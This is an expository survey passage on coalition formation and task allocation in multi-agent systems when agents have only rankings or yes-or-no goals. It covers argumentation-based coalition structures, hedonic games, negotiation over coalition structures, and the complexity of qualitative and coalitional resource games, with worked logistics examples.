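When each agent takes one task, the max-min assignment is easy to find. A program picks a grade, ignores every pairing below it, and uses matching to check whether all the agents can still get a task. The matching at the highest grade that passes is the max-min assignment. The *Sugeno integral* in the paper's title is a more general rule that also accounts for how important different groups of agents are, graded on the same scale. Finding the best assignment under it is NP-hard in general.

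### Coalitions as rival arguments

Amgoud's *Towards a Formal Model for Task Allocation via Coalition Formation* (2005) bases its framework for task allocation on an ordering. The framework borrows from argumentation theory, which studies what a reasoner should accept when arguments contradict each other. An argument can survive an objection because it is stronger or because another argument defeats the objection. Amgoud and Cayrol combined these two defences in *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-based Argumentation* (1998), and the 2005 framework applies the same idea to coalitions.

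It has three inputs:

- a set of coalitions, each with its task
- a *conflict relation*, which says which coalitions can't form together
- a *preorder*, which is a ranking that may contain ties and may leave some coalitions uncompared.

In task allocation, two coalitions conflict if they share an agent or take the same task. (This has to mean two different coalitions. Read literally, the published definition would make every coalition conflict with itself.)

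One coalition *attacks* another if they conflict and the other doesn't rank strictly higher. A set of coalitions is *conflict-free* if none of its members attacks another. It *defends* a coalition if, for every attacker of that coalition, some member of the set attacks the attacker. Amgoud then defines three kinds of coalition structure:

- The *basic structure* starts with the coalitions that nothing attacks. It adds the coalitions that these defend, then any that the enlarged set defends, and so on until there is nothing to add.
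- A *stable structure* is a conflict-free set that attacks every coalition outside it.
- A *preferred structure* is a conflict-free set that defends all its members and is not part of a larger set that does the same.

There is only one basic structure, but there may be several stable or preferred ones.

In Amgoud's version of the Shehory and Kraus problem, a coalition must be minimal, which means that it could no longer do its task if any member left. The four vehicles can form five such coalitions. Here they are in order of their 1995 values:

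| Rank | Coalition and task | Ranks it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 + A4 on t1 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 2 | A1 + A2 + A3 on t1 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | A4 on t2 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | A2 + A3 on t2 | 5 |
| 5 | A1 + A3 on t2 | none |

Nothing attacks A1 + A4, so it belongs to the basic structure. The coalitions ranked 2 and 3 both attack A2 + A3, but A1 + A4 attacks them both, so A2 + A3 also joins. A1 + A3 can't join, because A1 + A4 attacks it and nothing attacks A1 + A4. The basic structure is therefore A1 + A4 on t1 and A2 + A3 on t2.

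With a strict ranking, this procedure always gives the same result as choosing in rank order. Nothing attacks the highest-ranked coalition, and it attacks every coalition that conflicts with it. Only coalitions already ruled out can attack the highest-ranked one that remains, so the basic structure defends it. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the ranking. Every coalition ends up either in the basic structure or attacked by it, so the basic structure is also the only stable structure and the only preferred one.

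In a longer chapter in *Argumentation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2006), edited by Parsons, Maudet and colleagues, Amgoud adds a way to test a single coalition without working out the whole structure. The test is a game between a proponent and an opponent. To test A2 + A3 on t2, the opponent names an attacker, such as A4 on t2. The proponent must answer with a coalition that attacks A4 and isn't attacked by it in return. The proponent can use A1 + A4 on t1, which also answers the only other attacker that ranks above A2 + A3. Nothing attacks A1 + A4, so the opponent has no reply and A2 + A3 passes. Amgoud proves that a coalition passes exactly when it belongs to the basic structure. An agent can therefore respond to a proposal after checking only the attackers and defenders relevant to that proposal.

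Amgoud also proves that honest agents who assign the same values to the coalitions will all calculate the same structure, so they have nothing to negotiate. The agents would only need to share a ranking, since the framework never uses the size of a value. In Amgoud's illustration, however, the ranking comes from comparing numerical values, such as each coalition's benefit minus its cost. The framework accepts a ranking from any source, but the illustration doesn't show how agents without numerical values would agree on one.

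### Ties and missing comparisons

If the first two coalitions in the table tie, A1 + A4 and A1 + A2 + A3 attack each other. Every coalition then has at least one attacker, so the basic structure is empty and no vehicle gets a job. There are two stable structures. One pairs A1 + A4 with A2 + A3, and the other pairs A1 + A2 + A3 with A4. The firm was already unable to choose between these two. A tie between ranks 3 and 4 would change nothing, because A1 + A4 would still rule out A4 on t2.

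If the ranking is complete except for ties, the stable structures are exactly those that can result from choosing coalitions in rank order and breaking ties in any way. The preferred structures are then the same as the stable ones, by a result in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (2026) for finite frameworks where nothing attacks itself and every attack that is part of a cycle is mutual. Stable and preferred structures differ when, for example, coalition A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, and none of these attacks is returned. A ranking can't produce this cycle, because each coalition would have to rank above the one it attacks.

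Amgoud suggests that an agent could choose between several stable structures by valuing each one at the sum of its coalitions' values. This reintroduces the addition that the framework had avoided, along with the rescaling problem.

Missing comparisons can cause worse problems than ties. Suppose a firm can send its only crane to either a generator or a turbine, and its only truck to fetch either medicine or flowers. It knows that the generator matters more than the flowers and the medicine more than the turbine, but it can't make any other comparison. The generator and the turbine attack each other because both need the crane and neither ranks higher. The same is true of the medicine and the flowers, which both need the truck. All four combinations are therefore stable, including the turbine with the flowers, although the generator with the medicine is clearly better. The framework compares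 only coalitions that conflict, so it ignores the two comparisons the firm can make. Completing the ranking in any consistent way and then choosing in rank order would avoid pairing the turbine with the flowers, because either the generator or the medicine would rank first.

### Agents with different rankings

So far, all the agents have shared one ranking, but independent companies may each have their own. Combining these rankings is difficult for the same reason that adding up ranks is. *A Multi-Agent Coalition Formation Method Based on Preference Models* (Aknine, Pinson and Shakun, 2004) proposes two methods based on agents' preferences, one for cooperative systems and one for competitive systems. It combines the preferences with the *Choquet integral*, a kind of weighted average that allows for interactions between criteria. But the integral needs cardinal values because it multiplies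 the differences between scores by weights. Drissi Oudghiri and colleagues describe the Sugeno integral as its counterpart for ordinal scales.

The method in *Coalition Formation* (Aknine and Shehory, 2005) doesn't combine the agents' preferences. Each agent can use a numerical utility or just a ranking, and doesn't have to reveal it. Aknine and Shehory designed the method for a European project that searched the web for racist documents. Each agent applies one linguistic test, such as how often certain words appear, and no single test is enough to classify a document. The project had thousands of tests, too many to apply to every document, so the agents had to negotiate over which of them would analyse which documents.

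All the agents compare proposals with the same *reference state*, usually the current arrangement. A proposal is acceptable to an agent if it is at least as good as that. The negotiation works like this:

1. Each agent sorts the acceptable coalition structures into groups that it considers equally good.
2. An agent signs its best group and sends it to another agent.
3. The second agent sorts what it has received by its own preferences. It signs the structures it approves and passes them on. If the agents trust each other, it also says which ones it can't accept.
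4. If there is no agreement, the agents move on to their next-best groups.
5. A structure that all the agents have signed becomes the solution.

An agent concedes by moving down its own ranking, so it only has to know which option it prefers next. In the 2004 experiments on compromise, an agent instead gave up 20% of its equal share, which requires numerical values.

In Aknine and Shehory's example, two agents consider six new structures, E1 to E6, as alternatives to the current state, E0:

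| Structure | Agent 1's preference | Agent 2's preference |
|---|---|---|
| E6 | 1st | Unacceptable |
| E3 | 2nd | 2nd |
| E4 | 2nd | 3rd |
| E2 | 3rd | 2nd |
| E1 | 4th, tied with E0 | 1st |
| E5 | Unacceptable | 4th |
| E0 | 4th | 5th |

Agent 1 proposes E6, and agent 2 rejects it. Agent 2 proposes E1, which agent 1 could accept but likes no better than the current state. Agent 1 then offers E3 and E4. Agent 2 can settle for E3, its second choice, or wait, hoping that agent 1 will accept E1.

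Both possible outcomes are *Pareto optimal*, which means no other structure would make one agent better off without making another worse off. E4 isn't, because agent 1 likes E3 just as much and agent 2 likes E3 more. Checking this requires only each agent's own ranking, so the agents don't need a common scale. In *How to Form and Restructure Multi-agent Coalitions*, Caillou, Aknine and Pinson also find a Pareto optimal structure without combining preferences.

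But Pareto optimality is a weak test. E6 passes it, although it would leave agent 2 worse off than now. Comparison with the reference state excludes E6, but neither test settles the choice between E1 and E3. E3 improves on the current state for both agents, whereas E1 gives agent 2 its first choice and agent 1 no improvement. An owner of both agents might prefer E1 if agent 2 gained a great deal from it, but the rankings don't show the size of the gain.

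There is also no strong evidence that agents would make these concessions. Aknine and Shehory argue that compromise is in an agent's interest and cite the 2004 experiments, but those used money, prices that fell every round and fairly good estimates of everyone's costs. An agent with only a ranking can't judge whether its next choice is almost as good as the one before it or much worse.

Their own experiments measured how much work the negotiation takes. The agents saved effort by grouping related tasks, such as documents from the same website, where analysing one often helps with another. With ten agents and ten documents, they examined 8,983 coalition structures, compared with 45,927 if they had ignored these relationships. The amount of work still rose steeply as the number of agents grew.

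### Ranking the coalitions one could join

In a hedonic game, each agent cares only about who is in its own coalition. A Nash-stable structure is one where no agent would gain by moving on its own, and it may not exist because agents don't need permission to move. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya (2022), in *On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property*, give an example with two agents. The first gets 1 alone and 2 in a pair, while the second gets 3 alone and 2 in a pair. When they are apart, the first gains by joining the second, and when they are together, the second gains by leaving.

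Their paper is about partnerships that share profits equally, so every member of a coalition gets the same amount and there is a single ranking of coalitions. Choosing coalitions in that order always gives a structure in the core, meaning that no group has a reason to leave. Members of the highest-ranked coalition cannot do better elsewhere, members of the next could do better only with agents from the first, and so on down the ranking.

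Ties can make this outcome wasteful. Suppose agent 1 gets a value of 1 whether it works alone or with agent 2, while agent 2 gets 1 in the pair and nothing alone. Keeping them apart is in the core, because agent 1 has no reason to move, but it isn't Pareto optimal, because pairing them would help agent 2 without hurting agent 1. Choosing the larger coalition in a tie solves this case. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya prove that a structure that is both in the core and Pareto optimal always exists, but that finding one is NP-hard even if coalitions have at most three members. There is a fast method when coalitions have at most two.

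A stable structure can also have a much lower total value than the best one. Suppose ten companies would each earn 1 if they all worked together, but one of them would earn 1.01 alone, and any other smaller coalition would earn nothing. That company leaves, and total earnings fall from 10 to 1.01. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya prove that with n agents, a structure in the core has at least 1/n of the best total, so this example is close to the worst case. If the company earned 100 alone instead of 1.01, the ranking would be the same, but leaving would raise the total.

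### From partners to groups

An agent in a market of 20 companies could belong to 524,288 different coalitions, and nobody can rank that many by hand. Kerkmann, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Hedonic Games with Ordinal Preferences and Thresholds*, review ways to work out an agent's preferences from a shorter statement. They include:

| What the agent states | How it compares coalitions | Needs cardinal values? |
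|---|---|---|
| A ranking of partners | By the best member, or by the worst | No |
| Which agents are friends and which are enemies | By the number of friends and then enemies, or the reverse | No |
| A ranking of coalition sizes | By size alone | No |
| A value for each partner | By the sum or the average | Yes |

The ordinal methods in the table leave out a lot. For example, an agent that judges coalitions by their best member ignores the other members, except that it prefers the smaller coalition when the best members tie. The survey *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012) reports that, under this rule, a core-stable structure always exists if agents rank their partners without ties, but that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete if ties are allowed.

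Kerkmann and colleagues combine the first two methods. Each agent divides the others into friends, enemies and neutral agents, and then ranks its friends and its enemies. This adds a threshold, because a ranking alone doesn't show which partners are better than none. The agent then compares two coalitions, X and Y. X is at least as good as Y if two conditions hold:

- For each friend in Y, there is a different friend in X that the agent likes at least as much.
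- For each enemy in X, there is a different enemy in Y that the agent likes no better.

Suppose a crane company regards a truck company, an escort company and a storage company as friends, in that order, and a rival crane company as an enemy. It can make some comparisons but not others:

| One set of partners | Another set of partners | Better for the crane company |
|---|---|---|
| Truck, escort | Truck, storage | The first |
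| Truck | Truck, rival | The first |
| Truck | Escort, storage | Undecided |
| Truck | Truck, escort, rival | Undecided |

Lang, Rey and colleagues (2015), in *Representing and Solving Hedonic Games with Ordinal Preferences and Thresholds*, proved that one coalition is better than another under these conditions exactly when its members have a higher total for every set of numbers that fits the ranking, with friends above zero, enemies below zero and neutral agents at zero. If the truck, escort and storage companies are worth 5, 3 and 1, the truck company is better than the other two together, by 5 to 4, but if they are worth 5, 4 and 3, it is worse, by 5 to 7. The ranking fits both sets of numbers, so the comparison is undecided.

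The transport firm can compare whole coalition structures in the same way. If each coalition in one structure can be paired with a different coalition in the other that ranks at least as high, the other structure is at least as good under any non-negative values that fit the ranking. Neither the structure with values of 8 and 1 nor the one with values of 5 and 4 passes this test against the other, since 8 is above 5 but 1 is below 4. But if the same coalition does t1 in both cases, doing t2 as well is better than leaving it undone, as long as t2 is worth something.

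Undecided comparisons also affect stability. Kerkmann and colleagues call a structure *possibly* stable if it is stable for at least one way of completing the agents' preferences, and *necessarily* stable if it is stable for all of them. Suppose the crane company works with the truck company and could join the escort and storage companies instead. If it hasn't said which coalition it prefers, the current structure may be possibly Nash stable but can't be necessarily Nash stable. Before relying on this structure, a planner could ask the crane company which of the two coalitions it prefers, without asking it to put a value on every partner.

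### Preferences calculated from numbers

Many systems that allocate tasks with hedonic games, such as the GRAPE family for robots, calculate each agent's preferences from a numerical formula rather than starting from rankings. *Hedonic Coalition Formation for Distributed Task Allocation among Wireless Agents* (Saad, Han and colleagues, 2010) does the same for drones and other mobile devices that collect data from scattered sources. The devices and the sources are both players, and they join or leave coalitions according to a value that weighs the amount of data delivered against the delay. The process always reaches a Nash-stable structure. In simulations with five devices and up to 25 sources, the average payoff was at least 30.26% higher than when the devices divided nearby sources equally.

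Spradling, Goldsmith and colleagues (2013), in *Roles and Teams Hedonic Game*, represent people's preferences as utilities, although rankings might seem more natural. One goal is to maximize the sum of these utilities. In the online game *League of Legends*, for example, players may care which mix of roles their team has and which role they play themselves. Three players who all want the same team may also want the same role in it. Stability is also a problem, because if one player wants both members of a team to have the same role and the other wants them to have different roles, one of them will always want to switch.

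A formula makes sense for a fleet with one owner because engineers can measure throughput and delay. Once the formula has produced a ranking, an agent needs only that ranking to decide whether to move. But the ranking may change if the engineers change how much delay counts against throughput. The success of these systems is therefore not evidence that allocation works when people can only say which of two tasks they prefer.

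### What a ranking cannot decide

The most serious loss when tasks are only ranked is that the ranking doesn't show whether many small tasks are together worth more than one large task. Suppose a generator needs all four of a firm's vehicles, while each of four parcels needs only one. The generator ranks first, so a rule that chooses in rank order sends all the vehicles there. This is right if the generator is worth 10 and each parcel 1, since the parcels total only 4, but badly wrong if each parcel is worth 9, since they then total 36. Ranking the five tasks more carefully wouldn't help, because the ranking is the same in both cases. The firm could instead rank the generator against all four parcels together, but with many tasks there are far too many such packages to compare.

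The firm also can no longer judge an unfinished search. Präntare and Heintz judge one using upper limits that are sums of values, which can't be calculated from a ranking. The firm may learn that a better allocation exists, but it can't tell whether the improvement is worth another minute of waiting.

Sometimes operators believe that no number of deliveries should outweigh a rescue. In the example of the injured person, they had to choose a utility of 50 for the rescue, which implies that thirteen deliveries worth 4 each would outweigh it. If they rank the rescue first instead, a rule that follows the ranking will do what they want. But suppose one injured person needs all four vehicles and two others need two each. If the three rescues tie, choosing in rank order may save one person or two, depending on how the tie is broken. To prefer saving two, the operators have to count the rescues,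 which means treating them as equal amounts that can be added.

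## What if a goal is simply met or unmet?

Some agents don't need even a ranking. A hospital that has ordered a generator may care only whether it arrives, and a haulier may be content with any one of several jobs. Wooldridge and Dunne (2004) modelled such agents in *On the computational complexity of qualitative coalitional games*. A *qualitative coalitional game* has no prices, utilities or rankings. It consists of:

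- a set of agents
- a set of possible goals
- for each agent, the goals that would satisfy it (any one is enough, and the agent doesn't mind which)
- for each coalition, its *choices*, where each choice is a set of goals that the coalition can achieve together.

A coalition C is *successful* if it has a choice that satisfies all its members. In symbols, let G_i be the set of goals that satisfy agent i, and V(C) the set of choices open to C. Then C is successful if

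there is a choice G′ in V(C) such that G′ ∩ G_i ≠ ∅ for every member i.

Ågotnes, Dunne and colleagues point out in *Logics for Coalitional Games* that self-interested agents won't form an unsuccessful coalition, because at least one member would get nothing out of it. Even a successful coalition may not form.

### Three companies at a port

Suppose a truck company, a crane company and a storage company could improve a port by building a road, a dock or a warehouse. The truck company wants the road, the crane company wants either the road or the dock, and the storage company wants the warehouse. No company can build anything alone, but together they have these choices:

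| Coalition | Choices | Members satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Truck, crane | Road | Both |
| | Dock | Crane only |
| Truck, storage | Dock | Neither |
| Crane, storage | Dock | Crane only |
| | Warehouse | Storage only |
| Truck, crane, storage | Road and warehouse | All three |

The truck and crane companies form one successful coalition, and all three companies form the other. Together, the crane and storage companies could satisfy either one of the two, but no single choice satisfies both.

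The crane company is a *veto player* for each of the others, because every coalition that can build the road or the warehouse includes it. No company is a veto player for the crane company, and the truck and storage companies could even meet its goal without its help by building the dock, although they have no reason to.

### A stricter kind of core

Wooldridge and Dunne base their counterpart of the core on *minimal* coalitions, which contain no smaller successful coalition. The core of a minimal coalition contains every choice that satisfies all its members, and the core of any other coalition is empty. At the port, the road is in the core of the truck and crane companies. The core of all three companies is empty, because the truck and crane companies could succeed without the storage company.

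It isn't obvious that the two companies that want the road would leave, since they get it either way. In the usual core, a group leaves only if every member gains. A satisfied agent has nothing more to gain, so any successful coalition would be stable once it had made a satisfying choice. The stricter version makes sense if companies would rather have fewer partners, but the game doesn't include any disadvantage to having them. A single owner of all three companies would keep them together, since the storage company gets its warehouse and the others lose nothing.

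### How hard the questions are

With twenty agents and ten goals, a complete list of choices would need about a billion yes-or-no entries, one for each pairing of a coalition with a set of goals. Wooldridge and Dunne instead use a logical formula that is true if a given coalition can choose a given set of goals and false otherwise. The formula is often much shorter than the list, and checking one choice is quick.

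They studied fourteen problems about games in this form, and Wooldridge and Dunne summarise the results in *On the Representation and Complexity of Cooperative Games*. These are some of the main ones:

| Problem | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coalition | Does this coalition have a choice that satisfies all its members? | NP-complete |
| Goal realisability | Can some coalition choose these goals and satisfy all its members? | NP-complete |
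| Minimal coalition | Is every smaller coalition within this one unsuccessful? | coNP-complete |
| Core membership | Is this choice in the coalition's core? | coNP-complete |
| Veto player | Does every coalition that can satisfy one given agent include another? | coNP-complete |
| Core non-emptiness | Is the coalition both successful and minimal? | D^p-complete |
| Trivial game | Is every coalition successful? | Π₂^p-complete |

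A D^p problem combines an NP question with a coNP question, and its answer is yes only if both of those answers are yes. The last problem is probably even harder, because it involves a choice for every coalition, and there are exponentially many coalitions.

A short proof shows why even the first problem is hard. It starts from *satisfiability*, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. Any such formula can become a game:

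1. Create a goal for each variable, plus one extra goal, g.
2. Create a single agent that only g satisfies.
3. Let the agent choose g together with any set of variables that makes the formula true when those variables are true and the rest are false.

The agent is successful exactly when the formula can be true. For "(x or y) and not x", its only choice is y with g, and for "x and not x", it has no choices. A fast test for success would therefore also solve satisfiability. The difficulty comes from searching for a choice that the formula describes only indirectly, not from conflicts between partners, since the game has only one agent.

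Some problems become easier if adding members to a coalition never removes a choice. To find out whether a set of goals is realisable, it is then enough to check the coalition of all the agents those goals satisfy, because it can achieve the goals if any smaller group of those agents can. This condition doesn't always hold. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example of antitrust law, which may forbid some coalitions.

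All fourteen problems are about analysing a game, and none of them is to find an allocation that satisfies as many agents as possible, which is closer to what a dispatcher needs.

### Goals that use up resources

The 2004 model doesn't explain where a coalition's choices come from. Wooldridge and Dunne (2006) answered this in *On the computational complexity of coalitional resource games*. In a *coalitional resource game*, each agent has an amount of each resource, and each goal uses up certain amounts. A coalition C can achieve a set of goals G′ if, for every resource r,

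Σ req(g, r) over the goals g in G′ ≤ Σ en(i, r) over the members i of C,

where req(g, r) is the amount of r that goal g uses and en(i, r) is the amount that agent i has.

This is the same addition test used for capability vectors, except that a coalition can pursue several goals at once, so the goals' requirements are added together too. Shehory and Kraus then assign a value to the result, whereas Wooldridge and Dunne ask only whether every member has achieved a goal.

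Suppose the four vehicles from the transport example have different owners. A1's owner wants t1 done, A4's owner wants t2 done, and the other two owners are content with either. Task t1 needs (6, 1) and task t2 needs (2, 1), so doing both takes (8, 2).

| Coalition | Total resources | 1995 value | Successful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 + A4 | (6, 1) | 8 | No, it can do either task but not both |
| A1 + A2 + A3 | (7, 2) | 5 | Yes, by doing t1 |
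| A4 | (2, 1) | 4 | Yes, by doing t2 |
| All four | (9, 3) | 1 | Yes, by doing both |

The coalition with the highest 1995 value is the only unsuccessful one in the table. All four vehicles together have the lowest value, but in the resource game they can do both tasks without a penalty for what is left over.

Every resource game can be translated into an equivalent qualitative game whose size is at most about the square of the original's, but some qualitative games have no equivalent resource game. The port example is one, because the truck and storage companies can build the dock but all three companies together can't, whereas in a resource game adding members to a coalition never removes a choice. Even when an equivalent resource game exists, it may be exponentially larger than the qualitative game.

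Plans can also be compared without pricing the resources. A plan is efficient if no other successful plan uses less of one resource and no more of any other. A plan that uses six units of volume and one of lifting is better than one that uses seven and one, but it can't be ranked against one that uses five and two. At the earlier prices of 1 for volume and 2 for lifting, the six-and-one plan would cost 8 and the five-and-two plan 9. Checking whether a plan is efficient is coNP-complete.

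### What makes resource games hard

Testing whether a coalition is successful is still NP-complete in a resource game. *Parameterized Complexity of Problems in Coalitional Resource Games* (Chitnis, Hajiaghayi and Liaghat, 2011) studies which parts of the input make the problem hard.

The test is easy when there are few goals. With ten goals, there are only 1,023 non-empty sets to check, however many agents there are. A small coalition helps less, because each member needs only one goal met, and a coalition of five with 100 possible goals may have to consider 10 billion combinations. This is the same kind of growth as in the 1995 method, and Chitnis and colleagues proved that it is probably unavoidable.

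Their proof starts from the same graph problem as Service and Adams's, which here means finding k dots with no lines between them. Each of k agents must pick a dot as its goal. Each line is a resource, and every agent has one unit of it, so the coalition has k units in total. Picking a dot uses up k units of every line that touches it. Two joined dots would need 2k units of the line between them, which is more than the coalition has. So all k agents can achieve their goals only if they find k dots with no lines between them.

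Having few kinds of resource doesn't make the test easy either, but having few agents and few kinds of resource together does.

Chitnis and colleagues also corrected a result by Shrot, Aumann and Kraus, who had started this line of analysis in 2009. They had stated that with few goals it is easy to find out whether any coalition of exactly k members is successful. For each set of goals, their algorithm checked the group of all the agents that those goals satisfy, and rejected it if it didn't have k members. But k agents from a larger group might have enough resources on their own, and choosing those k agents is hard even when there is only one goal. Kraus continued to work on the model with Manisterski, Wooldridge and Dunne in *Solving coalitional resource games* (2010).

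### Two coalitions and one supply of fuel

Suppose two coalitions each have eight units of fuel, but the port lets them use only ten units a day between them. One coalition wants to deliver a generator, which takes six units, and the other a turbine, which takes seven. Either delivery alone is within the limit, but together they need 13 units, so the coalitions are in conflict.

If delivering flowers for three units would also satisfy every member of the second coalition, the two coalitions don't conflict, because the generator and the flowers together need only nine units. Two coalitions conflict only if every successful plan of one clashes with every successful plan of the other, and checking this is coNP-complete. A goal that appears in both plans counts once, so if two coalitions need the same road cleared, the resources for clearing it are counted only once. Oddly, this definition means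 that a coalition with no successful plans conflicts with every other coalition, because it has no plan that could avoid a clash.

If delivering the generator conflicts with delivering the turbine, the model provides no basis for choosing between them. Task utilities or a shared ranking of the two deliveries would provide one.

### Adding preferences over goals

Wooldridge and Dunne extended the 2004 model by letting each agent rank the goals that satisfy it. An agent may leave some pairs unranked. Suppose the truck company at the port would also accept the dock. It and the crane company now have two satisfying choices. If both prefer the road, they should build it. If the truck company prefers the road and the crane company prefers the dock, both choices are Pareto optimal and the rankings give no basis for choosing between them.

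A choice may also achieve several of an agent's goals at once, and a ranking of single goals isn't always enough to compare such sets, as with the family's four outings. Wooldridge and Dunne found the extended games much harder to work with, both for this reason and because they had to derive a coalition's preferences from those of its members. Testing core membership is still coNP-complete, though, and so is testing whether a choice is Pareto optimal for a coalition.

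In *Tackling the Computational Complexity of Understanding Coalition Formation in Multi-agent Systems*, Dowell (2010) has agents rank *teams* instead, where a team is a coalition together with the goals it will achieve. This avoids having to combine rankings of single goals, but there are far more teams than goals to rank. In *Cooperative Boolean Games*, Dunne, van der Hoek and colleagues keep the yes-or-no goal and add a cost for each action. An agent prefers lower costs, but never gives up its goal to reduce them.

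### Partial success, side effects and urgency

A yes-or-no goal doesn't allow partial success. *Resource Task Games* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2025) generalises resource games so that agents can complete a task to different degrees. In its example, power plants sell energy together to a company that buys at most 100 gigawatt-hours at once, and each plant receives the full payment for the coalition's total. If one plant supplies 40 and another 20, each is paid 60. After each subtracts its own costs, the first plant gains 20 and the second 40. If the goal were to sell 100 or nothing, this coalition would have failed.

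A designer could create separate goals for selling 20, 40, 60 and so on, and have the plants rank them. That would show that 60 is better than 40, but not whether the extra 20 is worth its cost. The model by Newman and colleagues uses numbers to capture this, which makes some questions harder to decide. Deciding whether a coalition structure is in the model's core is Π₂^p-complete, partly because each agent judges a coalition by the worst that outsiders could do. The exact difficulty of deciding whether any stable structure exists is still unknown, both in this model and in the original resource games.

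The basic model also has no way to represent a goal that an agent wants to prevent. Dowell, Wooldridge and McBurney (2007), in *The Computational Difficulty of Bribery in Qualitative Coalitional Games*, imagine agents who want to build a tower, dig a ditch or farm on the same piece of land. The model can exclude choices that do two of these at once, but an agent that wants the tower then has a reason to break up any coalition that would dig the ditch, perhaps by bribing an indispensable member. Dowell and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given agent is ever indispensable to a coalition pursuing a given set of goals.

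Urgency is also hard to represent with goals that are simply met or unmet. If an ambulance service lists both rescuing an injured person and delivering supplies as goals, either one satisfies it. If it lists only the rescue, delivering supplies doesn't count, even when a rescue is impossible. Ranking the rescue first solves this problem, but it doesn't show that the rescue must happen within the hour. Ågotnes and colleagues describe a version in which agents play a sequence of games and their goals can change from one game to the next. Its logic can distinguish a coalition that can satisfy an agent now from one that will be able to do so eventually, but it can't express how much the injured person's condition worsens with each hour of waiting.
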